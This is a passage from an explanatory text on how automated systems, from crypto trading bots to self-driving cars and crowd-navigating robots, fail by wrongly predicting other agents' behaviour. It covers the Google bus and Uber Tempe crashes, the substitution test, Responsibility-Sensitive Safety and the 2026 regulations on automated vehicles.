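Twelve years later, the owners of some trading programs lost about $25 million in 12 seconds because of a wrong assumption about counterparts. The programs were trading on Ethereum, a network of computers that maintains a public ledger of cryptocurrency transactions. New orders usually wait in a queue that anyone can read. Participants called validators then add them to the ledger in batches called blocks, and the order of transactions within a block can be worth a lot of money.

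A trading program, or bot, that detects that someone is about to buy a rarely traded token can buy the token just before them and sell it just after, at the higher price their purchase caused. *Who Is the Real Victim?* (2024), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, compares this to front-running, which is illegal when stockbrokers do it to their clients. The note cites an estimate that crypto bots had made at least $1 billion this way by October 2022, at the expense of small investors.

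The plan works only if the person who submitted the waiting purchase wants the token and the validator publishes the transactions in the agreed order. If the purchase disappears after the bot has bought, the bot is left with a token that hardly anyone wants.

Both expectations failed in April 2023. US prosecutors say that two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, spent months planning the operation and learned how particular traders' bots behaved. The brothers placed purchases as bait, and the bots moved to buy ahead of them. The brothers also ran a validator. They exploited a flaw in MEV-Boost, a program that most validators used to obtain ready-made blocks, to gain access to the bots' private orders and replace some of the transactions. The bots ended up buying tokens that the brothers were selling.

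This was partly a software fault, because the brothers needed the flaw in MEV-Boost to rewrite the block. But the bots' owners had also relied on validators not to try to rewrite blocks. To discourage cheating, Ethereum requires each validator to deposit 32 ether, then worth roughly $60,000, and takes part of the deposit if the validator proposes two conflicting blocks. A validator interested only in money will accept that penalty whenever cheating brings in more. The possible gain here was $25 million, around 400 times the entire deposit.

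The court case depended on what traders may expect of a validator. The prosecution's "honest validator" theory was that the brothers had deceived the other traders by taking part as validators and then not behaving as honest ones do. Coin Center (2025), a group that campaigns for the freedom to use cryptocurrencies, argued in a brief for the defence that "honest" on such networks means only following the rules that the software can check. It wrote that everyone expects validators to pursue profit up to the limit of those rules, and that the traders who lost money were themselves profiting at the expense of ordinary users in the same way. It added that Ethereum had introduced its system of validators only seven months before the brothers acted, too recently for any other standard of conduct to have become established.

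The brief is less convincing when it says that the brothers broke no rule, because it also says that the network automatically penalized their validator for proposing two conflicting blocks. Coin Center treats the penalty as a price that validators may choose to pay. The bots' owners seem to have assumed that it guaranteed no validator would propose conflicting blocks. Coin Center's reading better predicted what validators do, whatever its legal merits.

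Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and conspiracy in May 2024. The trial ended without a verdict in November 2025, after jurors told the judge that some of them had cried and many had not slept, according to DL News' *Jury left sleepless, crying and confused as mistrial declared*. Prosecutors wanted a second trial, but on 16 November 2026 the judge, Jessica Clarke, acquitted both men. She found that the evidence showed no material misrepresentation and that the transactions had not taken place "on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. She added that she was not ruling on whether they had acted morally.

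Courts in two countries have declined to punish people who exploited a program's predictable reactions. Sarao was convicted, however, because he traded on a regulated exchange and US law specifically forbids placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Even he was not prosecuted until five years after the crash, so the owner of a trading program cannot count on the law to make other traders behave in the ways the program depends on.

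### Trading losses with other causes

Some of the best-known losses by trading programs did not involve other traders' behaviour. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Its technicians had installed new software on seven of eight servers, and on the eighth an obsolete function came back into use. That function no longer registered that its orders had been filled, so it kept sending more. The substitution test separates this case from the others, because Knight's function would have stopped if it had been given the true number of filled orders. The fund's selling program and the two booksellers failed even though they had the correct figures for everything their rules used.

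Losses by language models that trade are harder to classify. In Alpha Arena, a contest in autumn 2025, six models each traded cryptocurrency contracts with $10,000 of real money, and four lost money. Poor price forecasts, heavy borrowing or trading fees could explain these losses even if the models did not misread other traders. To show that a model misread another trader, an investigator would need a record, made before the trade, of what the model expected that trader to do, and a record of what the trader then did. Account balances don't include this information, but experiments in which language models run shops or bargain with each other can preserve it.

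## Two early self-driving crashes and the line between perception and theory of mind, 2016 to 2018

Unlike rival traders, people on the road nearly always share the goal of avoiding a collision, but a self-driving car still has to predict what they will do. In 2016 a Google car drove into the side of a bus that it had correctly detected, after wrongly predicting what the driver would do. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman whom its sensors had first detected 5.6 seconds before impact. The Uber crash involved errors in both perception and prediction, which are hard to separate.

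### The bus on El Camino Real

The fullest account of the first crash is Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016). Waymo began as Google's self-driving project. The crash happened on El Camino Real, a boulevard with three lanes each way in Mountain View, California. Some of its right-hand lanes are wide enough for two lines of traffic, and drivers turning right keep close to the kerb there so others can pass on their left. Google had started teaching its cars to do this only a few weeks before the crash.

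On 14 February 2016, one of the cars pulled over to the kerb to prepare for a right turn and found sandbags around a storm drain in its way. It stopped, let other vehicles pass, and then angled back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph. A bus was passing at 15 mph. The car had detected the bus but predicted it would yield "because we were ahead of it", and the two collided.

The car's test driver was watching the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow down or stop. Google supposes that the bus driver expected the car to stay where it was. That would have been reasonable, since a car that keeps close to the kerb in a wide lane is usually letting others past, and this one had just waited while several vehicles went by. So the software was wrong about how the bus driver would react, and probably also about what the bus driver expected the car to do.

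Google then simulated thousands of variations on the encounter and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. In the merging rule, this lowers the probability p for one category of vehicle. The cars will now sometimes wait for a bus whose driver would have let them in, but this is a minor drawback. The change does not address the Google car's position at the kerb, which could also lead the driver of an ordinary car to keep going. It also makes the forecast depend more on the vehicle's label, because software that mistakes a bus for a car will again overestimate the chance that it yields.

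The bus's surveillance camera recorded the collision (Crowe, 2016, *Watch Google's Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus*), but only Google could know what its software had predicted. Google's account is somewhat flattering, since it describes the crash as the kind of misunderstanding that happens between human drivers every day. Still, by stating that the car had detected the bus, Google gave up the simpler excuse that the sensors had missed it.

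### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing an automated driving system in Volvo XC90 cars in Tempe, Arizona, each with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m., one of these cars, traveling at 39 mph, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across North Mill Avenue at a place without a crosswalk. WUWM, a public radio station in Milwaukee, named her as Elaine Herzberg.

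The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. The table below follows its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane, and Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the left. The first detection came from radar, and the later labels came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. "Other" is the software's label for an unknown object.

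| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
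| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of its forecasts put her in the car's way.

### Why the software did not predict the crossing

The ADS predicted where an object would go from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a typical goal for that category of object. It generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along the lane with the traffic. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

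Herzberg was crossing the road, but whenever her label changed, the software treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions. A single position does not show which way something is moving, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the software to record several positions, it applied the lane goal and predicted that she would travel alongside the car.

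Each change of label amounts to deleting the actions from the formula for inferring goals from actions, which leaves only the prior assumption about what vehicles and bicycles do in a lane.

Herzberg had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and 2.4 seconds later she was partly in the car's lane. If the lane was 12 feet wide, she was moving sideways at about 5 feet per second. Vehicles travelling along a lane hardly ever move sideways that fast, so even one second of the deleted history should have been strong evidence against the lane goal.

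Because the software predicted that the object would stay still, it also made a bad escape plan. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around the object to the right, the direction Herzberg was walking. Three-tenths of a second later, the plan no longer worked.

Even if the ADS had correctly labelled her as a pedestrian, it would not have assigned her the right goal, because it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The ADS could still predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only from their observed speed and direction, and only if it kept detecting them and labelling them as a pedestrian.

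Uber had plenty of evidence that people crossed outside crosswalks, both there and elsewhere. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber trained operators for such encounters on a closed course, using motorized dummies as pedestrians, but its software could not represent crossing outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian's goal. Arizona law requires people who cross outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles, so the software's assumptions about pedestrians were closer to the law than to how people behaved.

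### A second without braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the automated driving system held back its braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber had introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

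After the delay, the ADS braked as hard as its limit allowed if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The late forecast mattered more than the delay in braking. At 44 mph, or about 20 metres per second, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits, partly because braking took 1.4 seconds to build up to its maximum. It therefore had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. At 2.5 seconds there was still time, and the software had Herzberg's position and a label, "bicycle", that was at least half right, but it predicted that she would continue along the left lane. By 1.2 seconds, even if the car had braked without the delay, it would still have hit her at 30 mph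 or more under the same limits.

A system with fewer restrictions on its brakes could have made up for a late forecast. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, mainly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, partly because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it reduced the speed at impact to below 10 mph.

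### The operator who was expected to watch

Uber's emergency plan depended on a second person's behaviour. The company assumed that an attentive operator would see the hazard and take over in time. The car gave no alert when the one-second delay began, so the operator had to notice the danger unaided.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up with about 1 second left. An attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to respond, which the NTSB considers probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

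Like the designers of TCAS, Uber designed its system as if people would always act promptly. The company's own records contradicted that assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though supervisors seldom checked the in-car videos. In autumn 2017, it also stopped sending a second employee in each car.

The assumption that the operator would catch the software's mistakes was likely to become less accurate as the software improved. People are bad at monitoring automation, and the less often it fails, the worse they are at noticing when it does. The NTSB calls this automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. A system that depends on a human to catch its mistakes therefore needs a forecast of how attentive that person will be, and the forecast has to change as the system fails more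 or less often.

The NTSB named as the probable cause of the crash the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It also listed contributing causes: Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing of the road, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The board expects a system under development to make errors, so it focuses on the safeguards that should have contained them. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it does not identify which software error made the safeguards necessary.

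### The substitution test

In the substitution test, engineers give the software the true position, category and speed of every object from the start, then let the prediction and planning stages run as usual. If the car no longer crashes, the original crash would not have happened without the wrong estimates. If it still crashes, a later stage is at fault.

In a second run, the engineers also replace the car's forecast with what the other agent actually did. If the car avoids the crash with the true forecast but not with its own, it mispredicted the other agent. If it still crashes, the planning or control stage is at fault. The second run is less reliable than the first because the other agent was partly responding to the car.

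The Google crash is easy to classify as a theory-of-mind error about the bus driver. The car had correctly detected the scene, in which a bus was approaching at 15 mph behind a car near the kerb. Given the same input, the software would again predict that the bus would yield, and the car would again pull out. If the software had predicted that the bus would keep going, the car would presumably have waited. The motion model was not at fault, because the bus followed an ordinary course past a stationary car, as any bus can.

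The test driver's mistake supports the same conclusion. The driver had a clear view of the bus and made the same wrong forecast as the car, so the problem was not limited to the car's sensors. A human reviewer would probably have approved the forecast too.

Simulators make the test practical because they hold the true state of every object. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, use that information to check each stage of a driving system for errors separately. They attribute a crash to one stage only if that stage erred and all the others worked correctly. In a preliminary study, they tested Pylot, a driving system with separate stages, using two existing programs that search for crashes. Under their rule, 47 of the 98 failures found by one program and 190 of the 265 found by the other could not be attributed to a single stage. Many failures therefore have no single origin,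 and a substitution test can at best show which corrections would have been enough to prevent them.

### What a correct label would have changed in Tempe

Herzberg's death is one of the mixed cases. The labels were wrong, which is a perception error. Yet the software also lacked the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded history that it had already collected. Changing one thing at a time separates these faults, at least on paper:

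- **A correct label from the first detection.** The software keeps Herzberg's history and can see that she is walking across the road. According to the NTSB, it "might" then predict a crossing from her speed and direction. The forecast would probably have come in time, since braking did not have to start until about two seconds before impact.
- **A correct label that arrives late.** If "other" changes to "pedestrian" at 2.6 seconds, the software has neither a history nor a goal for her. It has to observe her again before it can predict any movement, with about half a second to spare.
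- **A stable but wrong label.** If she is a "bicycle" throughout, the software keeps the history but also assigns the goal of riding along the lane. In the real crash, the lane goal won both times that the table shows a label lasting, though a longer history might have outweighed it.
- **A correct label for someone who stops first.** Suppose Herzberg pauses at the edge of the lane, looks at the car and then walks on. While she stands still, her speed gives no sign of a crossing, and the software has no goal that would suggest one. Perfect perception does not help here.

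On this reasoning, a correct and stable label would probably have saved Herzberg, because she kept walking. But the software's assumptions about how pedestrians behave would still have been wrong, and that alone could have killed someone who behaved a little differently.

The label may itself have depended on an expectation about behaviour. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, states that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing at a place without a crosswalk. The board's final report repeats this explanation but also calls identifying objects a challenging task for any automated driving system, and neither document explains how the location affected the label. Even in this system, which had separate stages for perception and prediction, an assumption about where people walk may have influenced perception.

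Uber fixed both the perception problem and the wrong assumption about pedestrians' behavior. Its software now keeps an object's earlier positions when the label changes, and it can assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to soften an impact that the car can't avoid. When Uber reran the sensor data from the crash on software from September 2018, the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her crossing, and started braking with more than 4 seconds left.

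That rerun shows that the new software would have prevented the crash, but it doesn't show which change was needed, because the new version included all these changes and others, as the NTSB notes. To find out, Uber would have had to run the old software with only the label corrected, then with only the new goal, and then with only the retained history.

### How the two kinds of error differ

The two crashes suggest the following comparison:

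| | Perception error | Theory-of-mind error |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A wrong estimate of position, category or speed | A wrong goal, belief, degree of rationality or reaction attributed to the other agent |
| Rerun with the true scene | The failure disappears | The failure remains |
| Better sensors | Usually help | Help only if they reveal signs of what the agent intends or has noticed |
| Effect of the car's next move | None on where the other agent is now | Can change what the other agent does |
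| Typical repair | Better sensors, labels or tracking | Different expectations, or a plan that works under several of them |
| Example | Herzberg labelled "vehicle" | The bus that was supposed to yield |

The row on sensors needs some qualification, because a theory-of-mind error can leave traces that a sensor picks up. Video from the Uber car shows Herzberg looking over her shoulder towards the car about a second before the collision. Software that could interpret such a glance earlier in a crossing would have evidence of what a pedestrian knows. The Google car could have used a simpler measurement, the bus's speed. A driver who means to yield normally slows down, so the car could have waited until the bus did. This would have meant some waiting, but it would have worked without a better estimate of how often bus drivers yield.

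Theory-of-mind errors are also harder than perception errors to check against recordings, because a driver's behavior, unlike a vehicle's identity, can depend on what the self-driving car does. The video from El Camino Real cannot show whether the bus driver would have stopped for a car that had signalled earlier or moved more decisively.

Pedestrians also predict what cars will do. The NTSB could not determine whether Herzberg failed to see the car, misjudged its speed, or assumed it would brake for her. She had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, which may have impaired her perception and judgement. If she expected the car to brake, each party wrongly predicted what the other would do, as in the El Camino Real crash.

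### Networks without a separate prediction stage

The distinction between perception and theory of mind seems to require software with separate stages, which not all driving software has. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained a single neural network at Nvidia to turn the raw pixels of one front-facing camera into steering commands. Its only training signal was the steering angle that human drivers had chosen. Such a network has no list of objects that engineers could correct and no explicit forecast that could be wrong. One might argue that if it steers into a bus, there is no fact about whether it misperceived the bus or wrongly predicted what the bus driver would do.

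According to *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), the main advantage of separate stages is that engineers can pinpoint which one malfunctioned. The paper describes interpretability as a major remaining challenge for end-to-end systems.

But the distinction concerns what a system would have needed to get right, and engineers can test that without looking inside the network. They can rerun the crash in a simulator, in daylight, with a clear view and a plainly marked bus. If the network now waits, poor perception probably contributed to the crash. If it still pulls out in front of the bus, but waits for a bus parked across its path, it can evidently detect buses, and a wrong expectation about what the moving bus would do becomes the better explanation. The result is less certain than it would be for a system with separate stages, because engineers can't guarantee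 that the network has registered the true scene.

Many newer designs also have identifiable parts. Bojarski and colleagues had already observed that their network formed internal representations of useful road features without instruction. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, describes "end-to-end yet modular" systems, which keep several modules but train them together for the final driving task. One example, UniAD, connects modules for perception, prediction and planning. Engineers can at least inspect what passes between such modules.

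Researchers have started to read these internal representations directly. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) extracts concepts that humans can understand from end-to-end driving models, links them to the scores the models give possible paths, and adjusts the models' behaviour without retraining. It also finds that learned correlations without a clear causal basis often affect the predictions. A model could therefore contain a recognizable concept of "bus" and still choose its path for an unrelated reason. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses small add-on classifiers to look for signs of a coming failure in a driving model's representations of other road users, the car itself and the map. Their general warning may be enough to make a car slow down, but it does not identify the kind of error.

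So end-to-end training makes the boundary between perception and theory of mind harder to find, but doesn't remove it. The Tempe crash had already shown that separate stages don't guarantee a clear boundary.

### What California's disengagement reports counted

Two crashes cannot show how common each kind of error is. For several years the best public source was California's disengagement reports, which companies had to file every time a test car left automated mode. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a US Department of Transportation study, analysed 14,778 of these reports from 2022 and 2023. Where the cause was known, prediction accounted for about 24% of reports, planning for 21%, perception for 17%, system faults such as hardware or software problems for 17%, control for 11%, and localization, the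 car's estimate of its own position, for 9%.

Prediction was the most common problem in the reports, at 24%, but that figure mostly reflects one company's test cars and how that company described their problems. Apple filed 73% of all reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, and it gave prediction as the problem in about 25% of its reports in the first year and 60% in the second. That comes to roughly 3,400 reports, or about 97% of all those the study attributes to prediction. The ranking therefore does not show that misjudging other road users was generally a bigger problem than failing to see them.

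Companies also reused the same wording so often that only about 4% of the descriptions were distinct. When Khan and colleagues counted each distinct description once, perception moved ahead of prediction, with 19% against 10% in 2022 and 12% against 11% in 2023. This count is also biased, because it gives more weight to companies that vary their wording. Bosch supplied 45% of the distinct descriptions in 2023.

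California had not provided any categories, so the researchers had to infer them from short remarks. Companies also differed in what they reported. Waymo, for instance, simulated what would have happened without the intervention and left out cases where nothing bad would have followed. Human drivers initiated 86% of the disengagements, in some cases purely as a precaution, so a report did not necessarily mean that the software had made an error.

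Even perfect reports of this kind would not have measured theory-of-mind errors, because the prediction category contained a single cause, a wrong estimate of other road users' behaviour or path. It grouped misread intentions with misjudged turning circles and with forecasts that were wrong because of a bad speed estimate. Khan and colleagues say that their categories generally describe what the system failed to do, not the root cause.

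California has since abandoned these reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's 2026 rules, says that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead report malfunctions or degradations that prevent the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving and require a test driver to take over. They must also report hard braking and cars that get stuck, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It is unclear whether a wrong forecast, such as the Google car's prediction that the bus would yield, counts as a malfunction when the software is working as designed.

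## Fixed limits on what a vehicle may assume about others, from 2010

After its car hit the bus, Google lowered its software's estimate of the chance that large vehicles would yield. A machine that assumes nobody will yield avoids such collisions, but it may never make progress. Roboticists had already seen this problem in robots that move among pedestrians.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

*Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem". Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

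A rough calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose people are scattered at random, one per square metre, and the robot allows for each person to walk in any direction at up to 1.4 metres per second. After one second, each person could be anywhere in a circle of about 6.2 square metres. Together the circles cover all but about 0.2% of the floor.

Trautman and Krause argue that the problem has little to do with the individual forecasts or their uncertainty, even though better forecasts would shrink the circles. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) counts overlapping cautious forecasts as one cause, but agrees that a robot without a model of how people and robots cooperate can freeze even if it knows everyone's exact path. In a dense crowd, the gaps between those paths may all be narrower than the robot. People get through because others turn a shoulder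 or shorten a step for them, but a robot that forecasts each pedestrian separately assumes that no one will react to it.

Trautman and Krause's remedy is to forecast everyone's path jointly, including the robot's own. Their method, interacting Gaussian processes, assigns a probability to each combination of paths and gives low probability to combinations with near-collisions. The robot then follows its own path from a likely combination, in which the people around it make some room.

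*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reported 488 completed runs of a robot in dense crowds. Near one person per square metre, a planner that modelled people's cooperation did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without such a model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative one. A simpler reactive planner, of a kind common in robotic tour guides, failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

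### Cars that count on a reaction

At walking speed, a robot that wrongly expects someone to step aside will usually just bump into them. Cars face the same choice at much higher speeds. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argue that a car that merely predicts other drivers' paths and keeps clear of them drives defensively and is hard for people to read. Their car works out how a driver would react to each of its possible plans, then picks the plan with the best result:

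choose u_R to maximize R_R(x, u_R, u_H*), where u_H* is the u_H that maximizes R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

Here x is the current situation, u_R and u_H are the car's and the driver's actions, and R_R and R_H score how good the outcome is for each.

The resulting car merges ahead of a driver because its planner predicts that the driver will brake. When the same planner treats the driver as a moving obstacle, the car merges behind. The car also blocks two lanes to get people to move to a third, and backs up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first. The optimization produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them, and a user study suggested that real people react to them as planned.

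The researchers model drivers as noisy, with the probability of an action proportional to exp(R_H), so a driver usually but not always does what is best. The danger is that the planner uses only the single best response, u_H*. TCAS made a similar simplification when it planned around one standard pilot.

In an invented example, the car merges at 15 m/s, 15 metres ahead of a driver travelling at 20 m/s. A driver who reacts after one second and then brakes at 3 m/s² ends up about 6 metres behind the car. A driver who takes more than about 2.2 seconds to react hits it. If the car had merged behind the driver, the driver's reaction time would not have mattered.

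The driver may also refuse to give way. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview of this research, describes the encounter as a game in which one player leads and the other follows. If the car plans as the leader while the driver expects the car to give way, neither brakes.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Another approach is to set limits on what others may do and stay safe against any behavior within those limits, however unlikely. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed such a system, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

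They start from the observation that no car can be safe against everything. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, cannot stop them from driving into it. Human drivers cope by making reasonable assumptions about the worst that others will do, and the law expects reasonable care of them in return. RSS turns this duty of care into five rules:

1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
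2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Wait for others to yield, and never force them to.
4. Drive cautiously where other road users may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that can be prevented without causing a different one.

On a plain reading of the third rule, the Google car should have waited until the bus actually gave way.

Unlike ACAS X, RSS does not use probabilities, so a car following it does not need a well-calibrated estimate of whether someone will yield. The car must never cause a crash as long as other road users stay within the limits, but the rules guarantee nothing if someone exceeds those limits.

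The first rule leads to a formula for the minimum distance to the car ahead:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + a_accel ρ)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_front)

The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes a response time ρ, during which it may still be accelerating at up to a_accel, and then brakes at b_own or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_front. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

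Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 1 second, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 20 + 1 + 22²/8 = 81.5 metres to stop. If the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s², it could stop in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the minimum gap between the cars is 56.5 metres. If the assumed limit on the front car's braking is 6 m/s² instead, its shortest stopping distance is 33.3 metres and the minimum gap falls to 48.2 metres.

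Suppose the rear car follows at 48.2 metres and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² after all. The rear car has 48.2 + 25 = 73.2 metres to stop but could need up to 81.5 metres, in which case it would hit the stationary car at about 29 km/h. If it only held its speed during the response time, it would need 70 metres and stop just short. Assuming the worst about the rear car's own behaviour can therefore make up for some errors about the front car, but not all.

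This failure would still occur under the substitution test. Even with the exact position and speed of the car ahead, the rear car could follow too closely because it wrongly assumed how the other driver would brake.

### What a proof can and cannot cover

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer fixed limits to statistical evidence of safety because the evidence takes too long to collect. They put the rate of fatal accidents in human driving at one per million hours. To show that a self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Simulation does not solve this, they argue, because a new version of the software might behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way the simulator does not reproduce.

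With fixed limits, a proof can replace many of those miles. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance falls below d_min. The rear car must then respond as in the formula and keep braking until it has stopped or the distance is safe again. As long as the front car stays within its limit, the formula guarantees that the cars won't collide in the meantime. The rear car therefore goes from one safe situation to the next, however long it drives. It can also check each neighbouring vehicle separately and obey the strictest constraint, which keeps the calculation manageable in heavy traffic.

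*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the rule for following distance with KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about systems that combine software and physical motion. The proof also holds for code generated from the model. Monitors derived from the same model can detect when cars in a simulation depart from its assumptions.

A company can run a similar check on real roads by counting how often the car ahead brakes harder than 6 m/s². Sensors measure braking directly, but nobody can count how often drivers intended to yield. The proof, however, takes the limit as given. Choosing 6 m/s² rather than 8 m/s² means predicting that harder braking will be rare enough to accept, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to make that choice.

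### IEEE 2846 and the duty to consider assumptions

In April 2022, IEEE, an international engineering association, published IEEE 2846-2022, an industry standard for the models developers use to keep automated driving systems safe. For a set of driving scenarios, it defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers have to consider in these models. When one car follows another, for example, they have to consider how hard the car in front may brake. The standard also describes ways to verify that a model accounts for these assumptions.

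Choosing the values is a separate task, for which IEEE published a guide, IEEE 3321-2024. Two developers could both consider how hard the car ahead might brake, yet one could assume 6 m/s² and the other 8 m/s². The standard also excludes prediction and perception errors from its scope and does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. Its main benefit is to make developers' assumptions explicit, so that others can challenge them before a crash occurs.

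### What regulators ask in 2026

The European Union sets numbers. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes these limits:

- The car ahead may brake as hard as it is able to, and the ADS must still avoid it unless another vehicle has just cut in.
- When the ADS turns or merges, vehicles with priority should not have to slow down. If they do, the ADS may count on them to brake at no more than 3 m/s², after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.
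- When the ADS is travelling at up to 60 km/h, it must avoid pedestrians who cross in plain view at up to 5 km/h and cyclists who do so at up to 15 km/h.
- A vehicle that cuts in 60 km/h slower than the ADS must be at least 1.64 seconds from a collision at that moment for the duty to avoid it to apply in full. The figure is higher if the ADS is carrying standing or unbelted passengers.

The second limit restricts how much a car may rely on other drivers to cooperate. In the merging example, a driver who reacted as the regulation assumes would avoid the car with about 3 metres to spare, but one who was looking at a phone for three seconds would still hit it.

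Manufacturers may depart from these values, but they must document their assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service. If they add their own scenarios, they must provide evidence for the assumptions, such as accident records or studies of real driving. The regulation's examples of events to consider include pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In 2018, Uber's software could not represent this as a pedestrian's goal.

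The United Nations has taken a looser approach. In June 2026, its vehicle standards forum adopted global rules that require an automated driving system (ADS) to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, instead of passing a fixed set of tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which is based on the drafts, explains that regulators audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Draft guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* asks manufacturers to explain how they apply the standard of a "competent and careful" driver, and does not presume that any one method is best. A manufacturer could therefore use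 fixed limits or a statistical comparison with human drivers.

The rules have two versions. One is a binding regulation for countries that apply the UN's 1958 agreement on vehicles, such as Japan and the members of the EU. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own law. The binding version was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. China plans more detailed national provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

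### People who exceed the limits

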